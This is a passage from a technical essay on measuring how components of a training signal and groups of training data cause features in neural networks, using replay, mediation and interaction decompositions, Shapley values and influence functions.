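The score that Rofin and colleagues use measures progress by a squared mismatch, which gives more weight to movement that starts further from the final value. In this example, it scores A at 2 and B at 1, which match their total effects only by coincidence. If we replace B with a component that adds 1 to v whatever the value of u, the run passes through the same weights and makes the same updates, so the scores don't change, but A's total effect falls to 1. No score based only on the recorded weights and updates can distinguish the two cases, so the influence score describes the updates in one run and doesn't measure total effects.

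### Estimating the effect on later steps

The same problem arises in data attribution. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (2020) introduced TracIn, which scores a training example by summing the first-order changes in a test loss at each step that used the example. *Reciprocity in Machine Learning* (2022) describes this as credit for "actual" work done during training and contrasts it with a counterfactual measure.

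Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, derived the term that TracIn leaves out. We can adapt their formula to components. Let D be the rate at which the weights change as we turn up the strength of A, starting from D = 0. At each step,

new D = D − η(Aₜ + HₜD)

Hₜ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss at that step. Aₜ is A's own update, and HₜD is the change in the gradient caused by A's earlier updates. In the example, D is (1, 0) after the first step. At the second step, the loss −uv has second derivatives of −1 off the diagonal and 0 on it, so D becomes (1, 1) and the feature grows at a rate of 2. If B adds 1 regardless of u, H is zero, D stays at (1, 0), and the rate is 1. The correction gives the right total effect in both cases, but only because A's effect in this example is exactly proportional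 to its strength. *Unrolling SGD* (2021) similarly separates gradients at the initial weights from terms that depend on earlier updates, to estimate how hard it is to remove an example's influence.

*Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2025) is the closest published work to the graph described here. It estimates how a model would behave if the updates from one stage of training had not happened. It defines this effect with potential outcomes, the same framework that underlies the definitions in epidemiology. To avoid retraining, it carries the displacement caused by an update through every later step, using the second derivatives, the momentum and the weight decay (a small pull of the weights towards zero).

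Zhang and colleagues compared these estimates with actual retraining on three datasets of faces, online comments and chest X-rays. The correlation across test examples ranged from 0.55 to 0.98, depending on the dataset and the stage. A high correlation means that the method finds which examples a stage affected most, but the estimated sizes of the effects could still be wrong. They also prove an upper limit on the error that grows exponentially with the number of steps remaining, so early stages should be the hardest to estimate. The face dataset fits this, with correlations of 0.55 for the first of three stages and 0.84 for the last, but in the X-ray data the correlation was 0.93 for the first stage and 0.74 for the last.

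Schioppa and colleagues found a clearer decline in accuracy over time. They slightly reduced the weight of individual training examples, continued training from a checkpoint, and compared the resulting changes in test loss with those predicted by influence scores. For the language model BERT, the predictions were good for a few steps, but their correlation with the actual changes soon fell to around zero. They kept the data order and random seeds the same throughout, so randomness can't explain the decline. Such estimates are therefore best suited to short stretches of training. Removing a component and retraining is a safer way to measure its effect over a whole run.

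### Computing nested counterfactuals by replay

We can copy a training run's starting state and run it under both settings of an intervention, whereas a single patient, as Robins and colleagues point out, can't be both treated and untreated at the same time.

Let F(a, B(a′)) be the strength of the feature when A's own updates have setting a and B makes the updates it would make under setting a′. We can compute all the quantities we need as follows:

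1. Run training with A on, and keep a running total of each component's updates. The finished model gives F(1, B(1)).
2. Add B's total, without A's, to the starting weights. The resulting network gives F(0, B(1)).
3. Go back to the same starting weights, batches and seed, and train with A off. This gives F(0, B(0)).

The total effect of A is F(1, B(1)) − F(0, B(0)). Its own updates account for F(1, B(1)) − F(0, B(1)), and its influence on B accounts for the rest, F(0, B(1)) − F(0, B(0)). In the earlier example, where w moved from 1.00 to 0.25, this gives the same split of 0.60 and −0.04. If the feature depends on the weights nonlinearly, F(1, B(0)) − F(0, B(0)) may give a different figure for A's own updates, because the components interact.

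The calculation doesn't require assuming cross-world independence, because we compute B's updates under both settings for the same run. The recanting witness is no longer an obstacle, since we know both values it would need to take. Storage isn't a problem either, because each running total is only as large as the model, about 19 megabytes for Rofin and colleagues' Othello network.

The hybrid network in step 2 may be more of a problem. B's updates were suited to weights that A had also changed, and they may have different effects without those changes. In the single-author preprint *Training, learning and inference*, Wang (2026) tested this with small language models by applying the same recorded update to different sets of weights, and found that the effects on the models' outputs differed. Wang also applied updates at fractions of their full size, from an eighth upwards, and found that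 some effects levelled off or changed sign as the update grew.

A hybrid network might therefore lose the feature only because it no longer works as a language model. We can check this by measuring its loss. If the loss is close to that of an untrained network, the split is still arithmetically correct, but we learn little from it about how the feature formed. Removing A for only part of the run would keep the hybrid closer to a working model, but would measure A's effect only during that part.

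The three-step procedure is derived from the definitions. Nobody appears to have published a path-specific effect for components of the gradient. Rofin and colleagues replay a run to score its components, but they don't remove any from the replay. Zhang and colleagues switch off whole updates. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) studies the effect of removing one example from one step of a specific run. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) defines the effect of training on an example at a given step, but it estimates the missing outcomes under statistical assumptions instead of rerunning the training. Wang's experiments include most of what the procedure needs. They execute or skip an update from identical states and move recorded updates between states, but they do not divide the gradient by route.

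### What each level of access allows

Few people outside the company that trained a large model could carry out this procedure. The table shows what they could learn with less.

| Access | What we can compute | What we can't |
|---|---|---|
| Final weights only | What the feature does in the finished model | Which component produced it |
| Checkpoints, with the data and training code | When the feature appeared, the gradient components at each checkpoint, and approximate influence scores | The exact updates between checkpoints |
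| Full replay | Exact updates, influence scores, total effects and path-specific effects for this run | Whether other runs would give the same result |
| Reruns with new seeds | Average total effects and how much they vary, plus average path-specific effects if each rerun is repeatable | What happened in the original run |

In the two-weight example, the final weights are u = 1 and v = 1 whether or not B depends on A, and they would be the same if A had made both updates. Many training histories can lead to the same weights, so the final weights alone aren't enough to tell which one occurred. They can make some explanations more plausible than others, which is how Rofin and colleagues try to use their ratio Q.

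*Mode Dynamics* (Honarvar, 2026) uses public checkpoints of Pythia-70M, a small language model, to reconstruct how the model's outputs changed during training. The method finds directions in which many weights moved together, then estimates how movement along each direction changed the outputs. It doesn't separate the training signal by source, and Honarvar notes that the reconstruction doesn't compare alternative training paths. Making a causal claim required an intervention. In a small model trained to continue repeated patterns, suppressing the leading directions during training reduced accuracy on new sequences, while suppressing matched control directions did not.

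Anyone with a checkpoint, the data and the code can also measure the effect of removing a component from that point on by resuming training without it. The comparison needs a second run that resumes from the same checkpoint with the component on, in case the original run can't be repeated exactly. If the feature had already formed by that checkpoint, the experiment tests whether the component maintains the feature, not whether it created it.

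### What "off" means

The consistency assumption still matters for training runs, because "off" can mean several things. Abdullah X (2025) studied this for the removal of training examples in *Unlearning at Scale*. A researcher can keep an example's place in the batch but multiply its loss by zero, delete it and leave the batch smaller, or repack the remaining examples into full batches. All three procedures train on the same remaining data, but they produce different weights. When Abdullah X removed 1% of the examples from the late part of a run with a 160-million-parameter model, the weights from deletion were 0.33 away from the zero-loss weights, and the weights from repacking were 1.95 away. The procedures are therefore different interventions, but these distances don't show which one is best.

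The effect of removing an example also depends on how the program combines losses. Removal gives the other examples in the batch more weight if the program averages the losses, but not if it sums them. An optimiser with momentum and weight decay changes the model's parameters even when the gradient is zero. Abdullah X therefore had to specify what happens at a step where no examples remain, and chose to skip the update.

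Zhang and colleagues switch off single batches and whole stages of training in different ways. To switch off a batch, they skip its update and leave the momentum unchanged, while the learning-rate schedule continues. To switch off a stage, they restart the optimiser and the schedule at the next stage, so the estimated effect of a stage may include some effect of the restart.

The most natural way to remove a component of the gradient is to multiply it by zero, because this leaves the batches and the other components' losses unchanged. With Adam, even this intervention is ambiguous, because all the components share one scale, so removing one changes the size of the others' steps.

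We could let Adam's scale respond, or hold it at the values it had in the original run. Letting it respond is closer to what would happen if a developer trained without the component, while holding it fixed shows what the component contributed apart from its effect on the scale. The difference between the two results is a path-specific effect carried by Adam's scale. To compute it without storing the scale at every step, we could train both copies side by side and pass the scale from the original run to the other.

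### Repeating a run exactly

Replay depends on the same program giving the same weights when it gets the same inputs. This can fail because computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit. Graphics processors often add numbers in whatever order is fastest.

A training run can be repeated exactly under controlled conditions. Abdullah X continued training a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model for 1,266 updates on one graphics processor, then repeated the run. All 2,775,208,960 stored values of the model matched bit for bit, and so did the optimiser's state. The software used only deterministic operations, reset the random seeds before each small batch and applied the recorded learning rates. The log of seeds, learning rates and data order took up 4.1 megabytes, compared with 11.1 gigabytes for one checkpoint.

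Repeating the run took 3,192 seconds, about as long as the original's 3,183. Abdullah X did not test training on several processors at once, which is how companies train large models. The guarantee also holds only if the developer kept the necessary records, which can't be reconstructed later.

Splitting the gradient adds another source of rounding error. The direct, pre-cached and shared components add up to the full gradient in exact arithmetic, but the computed sum may differ in the last digit. A replay should therefore update the weights with the gradient as the original program computed it, and use the components only for the scores. A run that removes a component cannot do this, but it could be compared with a control run that computes the components, adds them all back together and trains on the result. If the control run ends up far from the original run, rounding alone can change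 the outcome, and the effect of removing a component is hard to interpret.

### Sensitivity to small changes

Early in training, rounding errors may be amplified rather than corrected. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) made two copies of a network, changed one slightly, and trained both with identical batches and no other randomness. They then measured the loss along a straight line between the two sets of final weights. If the loss rises along this line, the height of the barrier shows how far the networks have settled into separate solutions.

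Kwok and colleagues found that changing a single weight in a small image classifier at the start of training was enough to produce a barrier. The same change had much less effect when made after only 0.5% of training. Halfway through, only very large changes, about 10% of the scale of the initial weights, had any effect. A wider, shallower network and a slower increase in the learning rate made training more stable, but even together they did not remove the barriers. Adam made training less stable.

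It is unclear how fast the copies move apart. Schioppa and colleagues found that the distance between weights grew exponentially with the sum of the learning rates, but Kwok and colleagues found no exponential growth. Schioppa and colleagues kept a small change in the loss throughout the run, while Kwok and colleagues changed the weights once. Removing a component for a whole run is more like the lasting change, but it is far larger than either.

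Despite this sensitivity, the effect of removing a component in one run, F(1, B(1)) − F(0, B(0)), is still an exact number. But part of it may have nothing to do with the component, because almost any early change would have led training to a different solution. In an invented example, removing A lowers the correlation between a probe and a property from 0.90 to 0.75. This is evidence that A in particular matters if random changes of the same size at the same steps lead to correlations between 0.88 and 0.92, but not if they lead to correlations between 0.70 and 0.92.

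Repeating the experiment with new seeds provides a second check. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis recommend running each seed with and without the intervention, then averaging the paired differences. They suggest at least five seeds for small models and three for expensive ones. We can do the same for path-specific effects by carrying out the three-step procedure for each seed. Unlike an epidemiologist, who may learn a drug's average effect but never its effect on a particular patient, we get each run's own effect as well as the average. We can therefore see whether a component matters in every run or only in some.

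Kwok and colleagues trained only image classifiers from random weights, so we don't know how sensitive a small transformer trained on Othello would be. They tested language models only in fine-tuning, which starts from a pretrained model. Pretrained networks were usually much more stable, but longer pretraining didn't always help. On two language tasks, the BERT checkpoint with the most pretraining had the largest barriers. An audit of fine-tuning therefore can't assume that small changes will die out.

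### The same feature in another run

A replay that repeats the original run also reproduces the feature's direction, so the influence score can use a probe fitted to the finished model. Removing a component from the run may change how the network represents the same property. Suppose the original network stores a property in the first entry of a two-entry activation, and the altered network stores it in the second. The original probe, w = (1, 0), would not detect the property in the altered network, although a new probe would recover it perfectly.

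Two networks can differ partly because their neurons are in a different order. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, changes the network's activation vectors but not the function it computes. Kwok and colleagues looked for reorderings that would realign their diverged copies, but the ones they found did not lower the barriers. The copies' internal representations had also grown less similar, especially after early or large changes. Kwok and colleagues can't rule out a better reordering, but the result suggests that the copies had learned different functions.

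The solution depends on what we mean by the feature. If it is a labelled property, such as the contents of an Othello square, we can fit a new probe to each network and compare accuracy on the same games. The outcome we measure is then how well any direction represents the property. Some features may be robust in this sense, since Yuan and Søgaard found the Othello board in seven different language models. A new probe may also succeed because the property is easy to decode from almost any network, so we should use an untrained network as a baseline. To check that the altered model uses the property in the same way, we would also have to edit the model's activations along the new direction and see how its predictions change.

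If the feature is the original direction, we keep the old probe, which measures whether the component was necessary for the form the feature took. A component can matter for the form but not for the property, for example if the network without the component would have learned the property from another part of the signal and stored it elsewhere. Reporting both measurements would distinguish these cases.

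Features from sparse autoencoders are harder to match across networks, because they have no labels for fitting a new probe. Two autoencoders can find different features even in the same network, so training one on each network isn't enough. Researchers could match features by the inputs that activate them, but they would first need to know how well this works between two autoencoders trained on the original network. If a feature has no match even there, researchers can't use it to tell whether removing a component made it disappear.

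## When parts of the signal work only together

We can replay a run without one component of the training signal and measure exactly how much of a feature disappears. Turning these measurements into shares, such as 60% for one component and 40% for another, only makes sense if the separate effects add up to the whole, which they usually don't when components interact.

### A feature that needs both components

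Suppose component A raises a weight u from 0 to 1, component B raises a weight v from 0 to 1, and the strength of the feature is F = uv. Neither component affects the other's updates. F ends at 1 if training includes both components and at 0 otherwise.

Removing A therefore destroys the whole feature, and so does removing B. The two ablation effects add up to 2, although the feature has a strength of only 1. If we start with neither component and add one, we get the opposite problem, because each has an effect of 0 on its own. The interaction measures this mismatch:

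interaction = F(both) − F(A only) − F(B only) + F(neither)

Here the interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. A positive interaction means that the components have a larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects, and a negative one means that their effects overlap.

We could instead add up the effects of small updates, as the influence score does. A small change in u changes F by v times that change, so A's contribution depends on how far B has progressed. The contributions always add up to 1, but their split depends on timing.

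| Timing of the updates | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|
| A and B act together (v = u throughout) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| B lags behind (v = u²) | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| A finishes before B starts | 0 | 1 |

The final weights are the same in all three cases, and in each case removing either component would destroy the feature. Measuring progress by the squared mismatch, as Rofin and colleagues do, gives the same shares. A component that acted early may therefore have an influence score near zero even though it was essential to the feature.

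### Separating interaction from mediation

One component can also act through another, which is called mediation. In the earlier example where the feature was u + v, component B copied the current value of u, so removing A also removed B's contribution. A acted through B, but the two did not interact, because the feature is the sum of the two weights.

The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele devised a four-way decomposition that keeps mediation and interaction apart. Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, set it out for a cause, a mediator and an outcome that each have two values. In the notation of the drug and aspirin example, let I be the interaction, Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 1) + Y(0, 0). The total effect is then the sum of four parts:

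| Part | Formula | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled direct effect | Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0) | Neither mediation nor interaction |
| Reference interaction | I × M(0) | Interaction only |
| Mediated interaction | I × [M(1) − M(0)] | Both |
| Pure indirect effect | [Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0)] × [M(1) − M(0)] | Mediation only |

To apply this to training, let A be the cause, B's update the mediator, and the feature's strength the outcome. The next table compares the drug and aspirin example with three versions of the two-weight example. In the versions where B copies u, A acts first, and B then adds the current value of u to v.

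| Part | Drug and aspirin (points) | Feature u + v, B copies u | Feature uv, B acts regardless of A | Feature uv, B copies u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled direct effect | 20 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reference interaction | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Mediated interaction | 15 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Pure indirect effect | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total effect | 46 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

In the drug example, the sum of the natural direct and indirect effects was 15 points less than the total effect. This difference is the mediated interaction. The last two columns have the same final weights and total effect, but A supplies only one of the two factors when B acts regardless of A, whereas it also causes the other factor when B copies u.

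Ikram and VanderWeele illustrate the second situation with clownfish. All clownfish start life as males, and one adult male in a group turns into a female. The group of males is the cause, the female is the mediator, and offspring are the outcome. Neither the males nor the female can produce offspring alone, and there would be no female without the males, so the whole effect is mediated interaction. They contrast this with pure mediation, as when radiation damages the gonads and the damage causes infertility whether or not the exposure continues. The training equivalent of pure mediation would be a component that starts another but whose own changes to the weights don't contribute to the feature.

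The decomposition depends on the mediator's reference level, which *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* (Gao, Li and Luo, 2022) describes as arbitrary. The formulas above use "B off". If we use "B on" instead, A's effect is entirely a controlled direct effect when the feature is uv and B acts regardless of A, because A adds 1 to the feature whenever B is on. The mediated interaction and the pure indirect effect don't change, but the other two parts do, so an audit that reports those other parts should state the reference level.

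We can compute all four parts from two training runs, one with A on and one with A off. Let S be the starting weights, ΔA the total of A's updates in the run with A on, and B₁ and B₀ the totals of B's updates with A on and off. If F(·) is the strength of the feature at the given weights, then

- controlled direct effect = F(S + ΔA) − F(S)
- reference interaction = F(S + ΔA + B₀) − F(S + B₀) − F(S + ΔA) + F(S)
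- mediated interaction = F(S + ΔA + B₁) − F(S + B₁) − F(S + ΔA + B₀) + F(S + B₀)
- pure indirect effect = F(S + B₁) − F(S + B₀)

The sum is F(S + ΔA + B₁) − F(S + B₀), which is A's total effect. These formulas, like the three-step replay procedure, come from the definitions, not from a published experiment. They also share that procedure's main weakness, because several of the six networks are hybrids that training never produced.

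### Twenty-four ways to divide one effect

With more paths, there are more ways to assign the interactions. Daniel and colleagues counted them for two mediators where one affects the other, as in their study of alcohol and blood pressure. This setup has four paths. The effect along any one path depends on which of the other three are switched on, so it has 2³ = 8 versions. Picking one version for each path gives 8⁴ = 4,096 combinations, of which exactly 24 add up to the total effect.

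Each of the 24 decompositions corresponds to an order in which we could switch on the paths. We define the first path's effect with the other three off, the second's with the first already on, and so on. Four paths have 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 possible orders. By the same reasoning, three ordered mediators give eight paths and 8! = 40,320 decompositions.

Daniel and colleagues propose averaging over all 24 decompositions as one solution. A path's effect with all the others off appears in 6 of them, as does its effect with all the others on, so each gets a weight of 6/24. The six effects with only some of the others on appear in 2 decompositions each, so each gets a weight of 2/24.

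With these weights, the averaged effects are the Shapley values of the four paths. The Shapley value is a rule from game theory for dividing a group's winnings among its members. Each member gets the average of what they add over all the orders in which the members could join. With n members, the weight for joining a particular set of k others is k!(n − k − 1)!/n!. For n = 4, this is 6/24 when k is 0 or 3, and 2/24 when k is 1 or 2.

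The Shapley value averages each path's contribution over every order in which the paths could be added, so a path's share doesn't depend on where it is listed, and the shares always add up to the total. In the uv example, A adds 0 if it joins first and 1 if it joins second, so its share is 1/2 whatever the timing of the updates. Because the average includes orders that never occurred, the Shapley value doesn't describe the training run that took place.

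It also hides the interaction itself. Suppose again that u and v are each 0 or 1, and compare three ways in which a feature could depend on them:

| Strength of the feature | A only | B only | Both | Loss if we remove A | Interaction | A's Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| uv (needs both) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| (u + v)/2 (adds them) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| The larger of u and v (needs either) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1/2 |

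The Shapley share is the same in all three cases, but a developer who removed A to prevent the feature would succeed completely in the first, halfway in the second and not at all in the third.

Daniel and colleagues recommend reporting how much the versions of each effect vary, alongside the average. They say they know of no intuitive interpretation of the averaged effects for two or more mediators. They also suggest picking the version that fits the practical question. For a new medical treatment, they favour effects measured with the other paths left as they would be under the standard treatment. A developer deciding whether to drop a component from an existing training procedure would more naturally choose the version measured with everything else on.

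Gao and colleagues note that the 24 decompositions contain no separate terms for interactions. Their method divides the total effect into ten parts when there are two mediators. Six of these involve interactions of the cause with one or both mediators, and a seventh captures the interaction between the mediators. When one mediator affects the other, they restrict the definitions to keep the earlier mediator from becoming a recanting witness. Replay makes this restriction unnecessary for a training run, but ten numbers for every feature would be hard to interpret.

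### Where interactions come from in training

Products like uv are common in neural networks because an input that passes through two layers picks up a factor from each. In the simplest case, the first layer multiplies the input by u and the second multiplies the result by v, so the output is zero if either factor is zero. Circuits such as induction heads are more complicated, but they depend on two layers in the same way. A component of the training signal that trains only one of the two layers may appear useless on its own.

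The layers also affect each other's gradients. Suppose the product uv should equal 1, the loss is half the squared error, and both weights start at 0.1. The gradient for u is (uv − 1)v, which is about −0.10 at the start and about −0.38 once both weights have reached 0.5. If v had stayed at 0.1 while u reached 0.5, the gradient for u would still be about −0.10, so training v has made it almost four times as large. If both weights started at exactly zero, neither would receive any gradient, however large the error. Mediated interaction arises because removing one component can weaken both another's updates and how much the network uses them.

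Adam adds an interaction unrelated to the network because it applies one scale to the components' combined gradient. At the first step, A or B alone would move a weight by the learning rate η. If they push in the same direction, together they still move it by η. Their separate effects sum to 2η, so the interaction is −η, as if the components were interchangeable, even though their gradients add. Comparing results with and without holding the scale fixed shows how much of a measured interaction comes from the optimiser.

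### The four-model experiment as an interaction test

For each artificial task, Rofin and colleagues trained models with every combination of ordinary or myopic training and shared or untied weights. This factorial design lets us calculate the interaction between pre-caching and circuit sharing, which they don't report. The figures below come from their average accuracies.

| Task | Loss without pre-caching | Loss without sharing | Loss without both | Interaction |
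|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 | −0.04 |
| Conditioned Majority | 0.23 | −0.01 | 0.23 | −0.01 |

In Majority, removing either mechanism alone made no difference, but removing both reduced accuracy slightly, as we would expect if each can substitute for the other. In Conditioned Majority, removing pre-caching did nearly the same damage with shared weights as with untied weights, so we see little sign of an interaction.

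How certain this is depends on the variation between seeds. If Rofin and colleagues' ± figures are standard deviations over their ten seeds, the approximate 95% interval for the interaction is −0.07 to −0.01 in Majority and −0.07 to 0.05 in Conditioned Majority. If they are standard errors, neither interaction is distinguishable from zero. The second interval is wide mainly because the models with both ablations varied widely. Hilkens, Hammerton and colleagues (2024), in *Guide to Decomposition of Causal Effects Into Mediation, Interaction, and Direct Effects*, warn that tests for interaction generally have low statistical power, so failing to find one is weak evidence that there is none. Calculating the interaction for each seed and averaging the results could narrow the intervals if the four models with the same seed tend to vary together.

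Interactions also depend on the scale of measurement, as Hilkens and colleagues point out. Suppose A doubles u from 1 to 2 and B doubles v from 1 to 2, so that uv rises from 1 to 2 with either component and to 4 with both. The interaction is 4 − 2 − 2 + 1 = 1. On a logarithmic scale, each component adds the same amount whether or not the other is present, so the interaction disappears. No such change of scale would remove the interaction in the original example, where both weights start at zero, because only the run with both components produces any feature.

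For Majority, three of the four average accuracies are at the maximum of 1.00, so the test can't detect differences between those models. The interaction of −0.04 might reflect this ceiling instead of two mechanisms that can replace each other. Probe scores for the feature would be a better outcome to test, since they differed between models that were equally accurate. Restoring either mechanism raised them, but that alone doesn't determine the sign of the interaction. If the probe score were 0.4 with neither mechanism, 0.6 with either alone and 0.8 with both, the interaction would be zero, but if it were 0.7 with either alone, the interaction would be −0.2.

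The influence scores also hint at an interaction. In Conditioned Majority, the pre-cached component dominated when the weights were untied but not when they were shared. Pre-caching's contribution to a feature may therefore depend on whether the weights are shared, even when its effect on accuracy does not.

### Measured interactions between groups of training data

The best evidence on how often combined effects differ from the sum of separate effects comes from data attribution, where researchers remove groups of training examples instead of parts of the gradient. Many of them use influence functions, which estimate the effect of removing an example by using the gradients and second derivatives at the trained weights. For a group, they usually add the estimates for its members. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) notes that this takes little compute but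 ignores interactions and counts near-duplicates more than once.

*On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019) found that such sums correlated well with the actual effects of groups, but underestimated the effect of removing a group and overestimated the effect of adding one. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) reports that a group's total effect can be much larger than the sum of its members' effects. Redundancy would explain this. If two documents teach the same fact, removing either one changes little, but removing both removes the fact. In the uv example, by contrast, the effects of the separate removals add up to more than the effect of the joint removal.

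The 2019 paper left open whether the pattern holds for neural networks. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, tested an improved estimate on small networks as well as simpler models. They stress that additivity comes from the first-order approximation and is not a property of retraining. Their estimate keeps one more term:

change in f ≈ gᵀδ + ½δᵀHδ

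Here f is the quantity of interest, δ is the change in the weights from removing the group, and g and H are the first and second derivatives of f at the trained weights. We can check the formula on f = uv. At u = v = 1, both first derivatives are 1, and removing both components changes each weight by −1. The first term therefore gives a fall of 2, the same as the sum of the separate ablation effects. The second term adds 1 back, giving the correct fall of 1.

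Across six combinations of dataset and model, the extra term raised the rank correlation with actual retraining by as much as 0.67. Heo and colleagues chose groups of similar examples, where additive estimates do worst, so the usual gain may be smaller. Their estimate still computes δ by adding the members' separate effects on the weights. It can account for a feature that depends on a product of weights, but not for one component changing another's updates. When they added an earlier method's correction for the change in the weights, the results either barely changed or got much worse.

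Ignoring interactions can lead to bad decisions. Heo and colleagues selected 5% of about 270,000 instruction examples to fine-tune Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B for each of seven tasks. Choosing the examples with the best individual scores gave an average result of 57.3, which was worse than the 63.0 from choosing at random. Including the interaction term gave 66.9. On a set of school mathematics problems, the three methods gave scores of 19%, 47% and 53%, respectively. In experiments with small image classifiers, the examples with the best individual scores came mostly from a few classes, so the selection was highly redundant.

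Some groups of data are useful only in combination. *ProxySPEX* (2025) found both redundant and complementary examples in a standard image dataset, and the complementary ones belonged to different classes. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (Heidari, Arefin and colleagues, 2026) studied combinations directly by training a separate model on each of many subsets of the data. In one task, a transformer had to combine several arithmetic relations, such as "add 4" and then "add 7". Each relation appeared in several interchangeable groups of data, so the transformer needed at least one group for each relation.

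Heidari and colleagues then tried to predict the results for subsets they had not used. With results from 1,024 of the 16.8 million possible subsets of 24 groups, a model that only added the groups' contributions had a normalised squared error of 0.669. Adding pairwise interactions reduced this to 0.348, and their best model, which allows interactions between any number of groups, reached 0.071. Pairs were not enough because replacing a relation's last remaining group matters only if the subset also covers the other relations.

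They designed this task to produce strong interactions, and the gains elsewhere were smaller. When they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter language model on facts about sport and music, the additive model explained 58% of the variation in the results (R² = 0.579 ± 0.048) and their interaction model explained 67% (0.668 ± 0.084). A model with pairwise terms did no better than the additive one. In a news classification task, the additive model estimated Shapley values almost as well as the best alternative. Additivity can thus be a fair approximation for some training data and a very poor one for others, and finding out which case applies requires removing parts jointly.

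The same method could work for components of the gradient. Direct, pre-cached and shared components have only eight combinations, so researchers could train a small model on each. Testing only pairs could miss an interaction here too. If a feature needs all three components, testing any two with the third switched off would show no interaction.

### What to report before a percentage

Hilkens and colleagues give formulas for three percentages that researchers often quote. The percentage due to mediation is the pure indirect effect plus the mediated interaction, divided by the total effect. The percentage due to interaction is the sum of both interaction terms, divided by the total effect. The percentage eliminated, the share that would disappear if the mediator were held at its reference level, is the total effect minus the controlled direct effect, divided by the total effect. In the drug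 example, these are 43%, 46% and 57%, which add up to 146% because the mediated interaction counts towards all three.

An audit of a training signal should therefore report effects in this order:

1. The strength of the feature with all components, with each one removed, with each pair removed, and with neither component of a pair if the study has only two. The audit should name the scale and give the variation between seeds.
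2. The interaction between each pair, with an interval, and whether it changes when other components are off.
3. A percentage share, if anyone still needs one, together with the rule that assigned the interaction.

For Conditioned Majority, this would mean reporting that removing pre-caching lowers accuracy by 0.23 with shared weights and by 0.24 with untied weights, that removing sharing makes almost no difference, and that the interaction is probably between −0.07 and 0.05. It would then be fair to say that pre-caching accounts for nearly all of the joint loss. In Majority, the Shapley value would assign half of the joint loss of 0.04 to each mechanism, although removing either one alone did not lower accuracy.

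## Splitting the signal by training example, weight direction or loss term

The direct, pre-cached and shared components divide an optimiser step by route. The step is also a sum over the training examples in the batch and the terms of the loss, with one entry for each weight, so we can arrange its contributions in a table by route, example, loss term and weight. The influence score adds up the entries for one route. Methods that score examples or weights add up the same entries for one example or one weight, and some also count how one update affects later ones.

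### Influence functions

Suppose training has found the weights that minimise the average loss over N examples. We want to know how some quantity f, such as the loss on a test question, would change if we removed the example z. The influence function estimates this from the final weights alone:

change in f ≈ (1/N) ∇fᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here ∇L(z) is the gradient of the removed example's loss, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. Removing an example removes its gradient from training, and H⁻¹ converts that missing gradient into a change in the weights, which is larger in directions where the loss curves gently.

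Suppose the model is a single number θ, the loss is ½(θ − x)², and the data are 1, 2 and 6. The best θ is their mean, 3, and H is 1. The gradient for x = 6 is −3, so the formula predicts that removing this example lowers θ by 1, to 2. Retraining on 1 and 2 gives 1.5. The estimate is poor because the removed example is a third of the data. With 100 examples, the predicted change in θ would be only 1% too small.

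Neural networks rarely meet the formula's conditions, since training usually stops before reaching a minimum and there may be many minima. Bae, Lin and colleagues add in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) that the formula ignores when the model saw an example. If a model trains on one dataset and then on another, the formula treats the final weights as optimal for both, even if the model has forgotten much of the first. This seriously limits the formula's use for features that formed long before training ended.

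### Tracing an attention head to its data

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) adapts the influence function to parts of a network. For an induction head, f measures how strongly the head promotes the correct next token in repeated random sequences. The method uses only the gradients and second derivatives for the head's own weights, and scores only examples from the stretch of training in which the head emerges.

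They tested the scores by retraining Pythia models with 14, 31, 70 and 160 million parameters. For the smallest model, they scored all 1,024,000 sequences from steps 1,000 to 1,999 and selected the top 100,000. Blocking the gradients from the selected sequences delayed or weakened the head, while inserting extra copies made it form earlier. Doing the same with random sequences had almost no effect.

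The top sequences were highly repetitive text, such as XML, LaTeX and strings of meaningless repeated characters. To check that the method hadn't simply found repeated phrases, Chen and colleagues inserted other sequences with the same repeated two- and three-token phrases and a similar entropy and subject area. These had a smaller effect than those the method had selected.

The selected data mostly affected when the head formed rather than whether it formed. Models with and without the intervention eventually reached similar scores, and the head kept developing even when the researchers blocked 95% of the examples in a window. An auditor could therefore find a large effect or almost none, depending on when they measured the head.

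The patterns also transferred between models. A language model turned the top sequences into programs that generate similar text, and adding this text raised induction scores by 10% to 16%. Patterns found with the 14-million-parameter model raised the largest model's score from 0.508 to 0.558, while patterns found with the largest model itself raised it only to 0.521.

An example can also help an induction head indirectly, by training an earlier head that the induction head depends on. The influence score omits this effect because it covers only the induction head's own weights, whereas retraining includes it. The experiments therefore show that the method selects useful examples, but not that its scores measure their total effect. In the 160-million-parameter model, interventions weakened some heads and strengthened others, so measuring a single weakened head may overstate the damage to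 the mechanism.

The method also doesn't identify the route through which an example acted. The gradient from a page of XML has direct, pre-cached and shared components, any of which could have built the head. Splitting the gradients of the selected and random sequences by route would show whether the two groups differ.

### Differentiating through the training run

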